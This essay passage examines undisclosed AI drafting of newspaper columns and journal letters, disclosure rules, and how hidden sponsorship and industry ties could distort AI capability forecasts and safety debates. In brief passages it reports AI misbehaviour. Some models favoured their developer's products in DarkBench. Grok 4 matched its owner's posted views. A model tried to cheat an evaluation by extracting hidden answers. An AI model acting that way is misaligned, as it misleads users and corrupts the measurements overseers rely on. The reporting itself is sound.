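In most of these articles, AI wrote only part of the text. Russell and colleagues' detector labelled 86.5% of the flagged opinion articles from summer 2025 as mixed. Albergotti found that 10 of 310 columns were at least 80% AI and another 40 were partly AI, and he was surprised there were so few. The Times published 12 of the 50 and the Post 17, which leaves 21 for the Journal. More than half came from newspapers that forbid contributors to use AI.

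The authors Pangram flagged are mostly guests, including senators, governors, chief executives and Nobel laureates. Science and technology had the highest share of flagged opinion articles, at 9.0% in 2025, up from 1.2% a year earlier. The category covers much more than AI but presumably includes most of the columns about it.

Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged news articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use. The researchers also describe AI use in opinion articles as almost completely undisclosed, but they give no comparable count. Two of the eight authors, Emi and Spero, developed Pangram and have an interest in showing that it works. The team released links to all the articles, so readers can repeat the analysis.

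### Letters to medical journals

Medical journals also print short opinion pieces, as letters about articles they have published. In July 2025 the malaria researcher Carlos Chaccour and colleagues reported a trial of the drug ivermectin in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Within about two days the journal had received a letter with objections. One objection relied on an earlier paper that Chaccour had co-written, but misreported its findings.

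Chaccour suspected a chatbot, and he and his colleagues later analysed more than 730,000 letters published since 2005. From 2023, people who had rarely or never written to journals began publishing letters in large numbers. By the team's count, about 3% of authors active between 2023 and 2025 produced about 22% of the letters. A sudden jump in output is indirect evidence of AI, but the timing fits the arrival of ChatGPT, and few people could write dozens of informed letters on unrelated diseases without help.

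Letters are published quickly, which attracted Wyeth and also benefits the new letter writers. A published letter counts as a publication in the databases that universities consult, and no company needs to commission it. The harm differs, though, because these letters take up space and editors' time and force authors to answer objections that nobody has thought through, rather than promoting a product.

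### Rules on disclosing AI

The ICMJE has a rule on AI, and Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University found that 70% of the roughly 5,100 journals they examined had also adopted an AI policy. AI use grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. He and Bu also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed AI use.

He and Bu could not say how many of those 75,000 authors had something to disclose. The American Association for Cancer Research came closer to an answer by running Pangram on manuscripts submitted to its own journals, and found AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024. Fewer than a quarter of authors who used AI disclosed it when the journals asked.

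Authors who admit using AI lose credibility, while their readers gain little protection. Russell and colleagues cite studies in which readers trusted an article less once they knew a machine had written it, although such labels often failed to make the text less persuasive. Mathematicians seem to find the admission easier. The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Some of the rise must reflect growing use, but a proof is right or wrong whoever found it, so crediting a model gives readers no reason to doubt the theorem, whereas a columnist whose authority rests on personal judgement risks losing readers' trust.

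Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest to disclose this. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, three weeks before Druckenmiller's column appeared. But a large exemption covers text that has gone through "human review or editorial control" if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Newspaper columns normally meet both conditions, so a European newspaper could have printed the column without a label. A company blog with a responsible editor could probably do the same. The exemption treats a human check as a substitute for telling readers, which is close to Gigot's position.

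Newspapers can ask for more than the law does. The Post makes guest writers confirm that AI did not create or manipulate their submission, and Spiers, in *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed*, reports that her contract as a Times contributing writer forbids any use of AI in writing her columns. Such promises at least mean that writers must make a false statement to hide their use of AI, and Lisa Bero wanted journals to make this true of ghostwriting too. But a total ban gives someone who used AI to fix grammar the same reason to stay quiet as someone who used it for the whole draft. Russell and colleagues suggest sorting uses into those that need no disclosure, those that need it, and those a newspaper will not accept. Dhawan proposes attaching a short account of where the ideas came from, what the AI did and what thinking the human did.

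Technical labels would not replace such an account. According to Dhawan, Anthropic announced in August that its Claude models would embed an invisible watermark in their text. A watermark could identify the model's maker, which Pangram's score does not. But people who use Claude only for proofreading objected that the watermark would cast suspicion on their own work.

### How AI drafting differs from ghostwriting

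Wyeth settled on a message before it looked for an author, whereas people who use a chatbot usually start the article themselves and decide what to argue. AI-drafted commentary doesn't have to involve an outside interest, so it is less troubling than ghostwriting in the respect that mattered most in medicine.

Wyeth had to pay DesignWrite for every review, while a chatbot drafts a column in under a minute for almost nothing. So an expert can now sign far more articles than before, and a sponsor can supply drafts to many experts without hiring a firm.

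AI drafting also leaves less evidence. Ghostwriters such as Michael Anello sometimes talk about their work, and their firms keep emails. When a chatbot writes the draft, the only record may be a conversation that the author can delete.

The remaining difference from medical ghostwriting is that the AI's developer may itself have an interest in the debate. A few tests bear on whether models favour their developers. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) put 660 prompts to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Some prompts asked a model to compare chatbots, to test whether it would promote its developer's products over rivals', and some models did. However, the researchers used language models to score the answers, and all the models they tested are now several generations old.

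xAI's Grok 4 gave a more direct example in July 2025. Users who asked for its opinion on contested subjects such as the war in Gaza saw it search for what Elon Musk, the company's owner, had posted before it answered. xAI explained that the model, knowing who had built it, had looked for the company's or Musk's views in order to match them, and changed its instructions. Nobody at xAI needed to have intended this, and users noticed only because Grok displayed its searches.

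Neither case involved a column about AI policy. *DarkBench* concerned product recommendations, and Grok's searches concerned its own stated opinions. Jakesch and colleagues' experiment shows that a slanted assistant can shift its user's views, but the researchers built in the slant deliberately. We don't yet know whether a lab's model softens a critic's column about that lab, but this is much easier to investigate than Wyeth's influence on its authors. Anyone can give the same notes to models from several companies, ask each for a column on a bill that only one of the companies opposes, and compare the drafts.

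## How hidden authorship could shift forecasts and safety debates

Most people form a view of AI from several articles, and they give more weight to a conclusion that several specialists seem to have reached separately. Hidden authors and sponsors can mislead readers in three ways. The first is false independence, where several bylines conceal one source. The second is selection, where unwelcome findings never appear. The third is repetition, where later authors cite a slanted text in papers, policy documents and reference works until its conclusion looks like common knowledge. Nobody has yet exposed a ghostwritten forecast of AI capability, so the evidence has to come from neighbouring fields and, for false independence, from arithmetic.

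### Ten forecasters and one sponsor

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their capabilities by time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time.

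In an invented example, ten experts each publish an estimate of the doubling time. Six work independently, and their estimates average 5.0 months. The other four sign texts from the same sponsor, all giving 3.5 months. A reader who does not know about the sponsor averages all ten and gets 4.4 months. With a doubling time of *d* months, a 27-hour horizon grows to 27 × 2^(12/*d*) hours in a year.

| Estimates the reader averages | Average doubling time | Horizon after one year |
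|---|---|---|
| The six independent ones | 5.0 months | about 143 hours |
| All ten, with the sponsor's figure at 3.5 | 4.4 months | about 179 hours |
| The same, counting the sponsor once | 4.8 months | about 154 hours |
| All ten, with the sponsor's figure at 6.5 | 5.6 months | about 119 hours |

The four sponsored texts raise the one-year forecast by a quarter and the two-year forecast by 57%, from about 752 hours to 1,184. The effect looks smaller as a difference in dates. The forecast reaches a horizon of 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, after 11.3 months instead of 12.8, and a difference of six weeks would matter to few laws.

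Taking the median, the usual protection against outliers, would not help. If the six independent estimates were 4.0, 4.5, 4.8, 5.2, 5.5 and 6.0, their median and mean would both be 5.0. Adding four estimates of 3.5 lowers the median to 4.25 and the mean only to 4.4. A median limits the effect of one extreme estimate, but here four of the ten are identical and low.

False independence also makes the average look more reliable than it is. Suppose that every estimate, including the sponsor's, is an honest attempt with the same variance σ², a measure of how far estimates typically stray from the truth. The average of ten independent estimates has a variance of 0.1σ². In the example, the sponsor's single figure has a weight of 0.4 and each of the other six a weight of 0.1, so the variance is (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²)σ², or 0.22σ². The ten texts are therefore only as informative as about 4.5 independent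 ones (1/0.22). Averaging the six independent estimates alone would be more reliable, and including the sponsor's figure once would be better still. A reader who treats all ten as independent understates the margin of error by about a third. If the sponsor chose its figure to suit itself, this calculation understates the error, because a deliberate slant does not average out.

The invented sponsor's estimate could still be right. Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is almost the same figure. Either way, the reader in the example is wrong about how many people reached the estimate separately.

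### One chart behind many forecasts

Forecasters can also share a source without any sponsor, as with METR's chart of time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's tasks "the best benchmark currently available" for extrapolating to very capable AI. Transformer acknowledges that it often cites the chart too. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the chart is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a research synthesis used by policymakers, and other experts use it to forecast capabilities and economic effects.

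If ten experts rely on the chart, their errors will tend to go in the same direction. When any two estimates have a correlation of ρ, ten estimates are as informative as 10/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, again an invented figure, that is 2.7, fewer than in the example with the sponsor. An openly cited source that everyone uses can make forecasts less independent than a hidden sponsor does. But readers can see that forecasts cite METR, and they can check its work.

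Several people have checked METR's time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, questioned how METR sets the human time for each task. METR averages the successful human attempts, which may be few, and treats the result as exact. Allowing for the uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI models from 228 tasks. The models found tasks that take people 30 minutes hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In March, METR (2026) also explained that fixing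 a modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

A correction reaches only readers who check the source again. Papers kept citing the glyphosate review without caveats for years after the court released Monsanto's emails. A policy paper that took a time horizon from METR's chart before the correction will contain the old number until someone revises it.

### Findings that never appear

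A sponsor can influence a debate without writing anything, by deciding which results the public sees. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe how technology companies do this, mostly without fraud. Companies' own scientists usually need approval to publish, so favourable work is published more easily. Companies can also fund academics whose views already suit them, without interfering in their work.

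Companies can also hold welcome and unwelcome results to different standards. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Facebook's owner, Meta, accepted p values up to 0.1 in research on how its platform benefits well-being. Studies of the 2020 US election that Meta took part in used much stricter rules. In one, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform. The p value rose from 0.015 to 0.076 after correction for the number of outcomes tested, and the researchers did not count the result as significant. Strict correction is good practice, as Study 329 showed. But a reader who compares the two sets of papers will see proven benefits and unproven harms, even though the evidence for the harm was at least as strong by the looser standard.

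Outside evaluators of AI models work under terms that permit selective reporting, but they disclose those terms. In its summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) noted that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) stated that the company's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Most articles on the medical trials that Kasenda and colleagues examined did not mention such rights.

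Anthropic used its rights most heavily in a report on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate which ones depended on redacted evidence.

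Readers who know that evidence is missing may still guess wrongly about it. In the newsletter commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to make, but METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The conclusion that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed may be correct, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

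A sponsor can also influence a forecast by choosing among honest methods. METR (2026) reported that its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when it changed its set of tasks in January. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate analysis inspired by METR's, gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a range of 3.8 to 5.8. It puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, compared with METR's estimate of about 12. A company that wanted a particular number could commission several sound analyses and publish the one it liked, and every author on the published paper would still have done the work and believed the result.

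### Undeclared ties in social media research

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, the same four researchers (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) then measured how often readers can see a company's involvement. They took 295 papers about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals, and searched public records for authors whom Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had employed or funded, or who had published with the companies' staff. They counted only ties within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

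In 20% of the papers, readers could find a link to one of the companies in a byline, a declaration or an acknowledgement. In 49%, the team's search turned up ties that the authors should have declared. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. Where the team could identify a paper's academic editor, that editor had ties of their own in about a third of cases, and no published paper mentioned this.

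Papers with industry ties had about twice the reach of the rest, with more citations in research and policy documents and more mentions in news articles, on social media and on Wikipedia. This is the most direct evidence that papers with hidden interests behind them can also be repeated more, but the study cannot show why. Companies may promote papers they like. They also hold data that nobody else has, which makes their papers more interesting, and they may seek out scientists who are already prominent.

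The finding that half of the literature has a tie is also less alarming than it sounds, because a paper counts if one author has one tie. The most common tie was having written a paper with a company employee, and a Google grant counts even if the study is about Twitter. These ties don't show that any finding was wrong. The team had also argued, before collecting these data, that industry was already distorting research on technology. Outsiders cannot check its coding because it has not released the dataset, which would identify individuals. But the count probably misses many ties. When the team compared editors' CVs with the public records it had used for authors, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

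Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had company ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie. A reader who finds a dozen leading papers in agreement may be reading the same small group of company-connected scientists several times.

Company ties were more common than expected in research on why users share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms work. The papers on users may all be accurate, but together they direct attention towards users' choices and away from the platforms.

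### Industry ties in AI research

The closest measures for AI mainly count industry ties that readers can already see. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, using the funding that authors acknowledged. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, perhaps because companies had begun to publish through their own channels. Of the company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Companies' computing power could explain much of that difference.

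*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) looked for conflicts of interest in authors' employers rather than their grants. Of 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots, 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation, and in 2024 over a third did. The Association for Computational Linguistics, whose conferences and journals published the papers, did not require a conflict-of-interest statement. Bosten and Kleinberg propose adding a conflict-of-interest checkbox at submission.

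Gnewuch and Ruas cite an older finding, closer to the debate on AI policy, that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had an author with financial ties to large technology companies. As they report it, the figure doesn't separate declared ties from undeclared ones. So the visible share of industry involvement in AI research is at least as large as in social media research, but the hidden share is unknown, and applying the ratio from social media research would be guesswork. For newspaper columns, newsletters and forecasts, even the visible share is unknown.

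### How soon the facts catch up

Outsiders can soon expose a slanted capability forecast. They can run a released model on public tasks, and a proof or program either works or doesn't, regardless of who funded it. Forecasting contests record dated predictions and score them against what happens. Four months after OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score, Epoch published a much lower one.

An honest forecast can change quickly. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest software time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By 5 March, METR had measured a new model at about 12 hours, up from five for the best earlier one. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to that forecast, but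 the two numbers are not strictly comparable because METR now uses harder tasks.

These checks are weaker than they look because a contest on time horizons is only as reliable as the measurements used to settle it. For the 12-hour model, METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model's limits. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting a task's hidden answers. A high score on checkable tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on other work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

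Claims about safety and policy can go much longer without a test than forecasts can. If a lab's sponsored experts write that a model is safe to release and a year passes without a disaster, the experts may have been right or everyone may have been lucky. If they write that a licensing law would drive research abroad and the law fails, nobody will see what it would have done. Doctors gave up a favourable view of hormone therapy within months of a large randomised trial, but legislators can't run such a trial on a national AI law. They have to weigh arguments, and they also consider how many respected people seem to hold a view. So false independence probably matters more in debates about AI safety than in forecasts, even though its effect on a forecast is easier to calculate.

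### Which way the bias would run

A reader who learns that a drug company wrote an article knows roughly how to adjust for it, since the company wants its drug to look effective and safe. An AI lab's interests conflict, because it gains from looking powerful to investors and customers but safe, or at least unthreatening, to regulators.

In documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, at which AI makes progress twice as fast as its best earlier pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. An investor may read Anthropic's statement as a promise of growth, and a legislator may read it as a reason to intervene. Companies can be sued for misleading statements in such filings, so the statement may simply be Anthropic's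 honest view.

Labs also publish figures that make their models look weaker. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared a popular extrapolation from benchmarks with internal OpenAI and Google data on the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A company intent only on impressing investors would be unlikely to have released those data. Low figures might calm regulators, but Hong's results suggest they may also be accurate.

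In the invented example, a reader who learned that the sponsor was a lab would have reason to count its four texts as one, but still would not know whether 3.5 months was too short or too long.

Groups that worry about AI also have interests. A short doubling time strengthens their case for urgent regulation and helps them raise money for it. A lab seeking investors may favour the same number. When a lab and its critics agree that progress is very fast, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because both may gain from that conclusion. An estimate carries more weight if its author would have preferred a different result or if outsiders can repeat the measurement.
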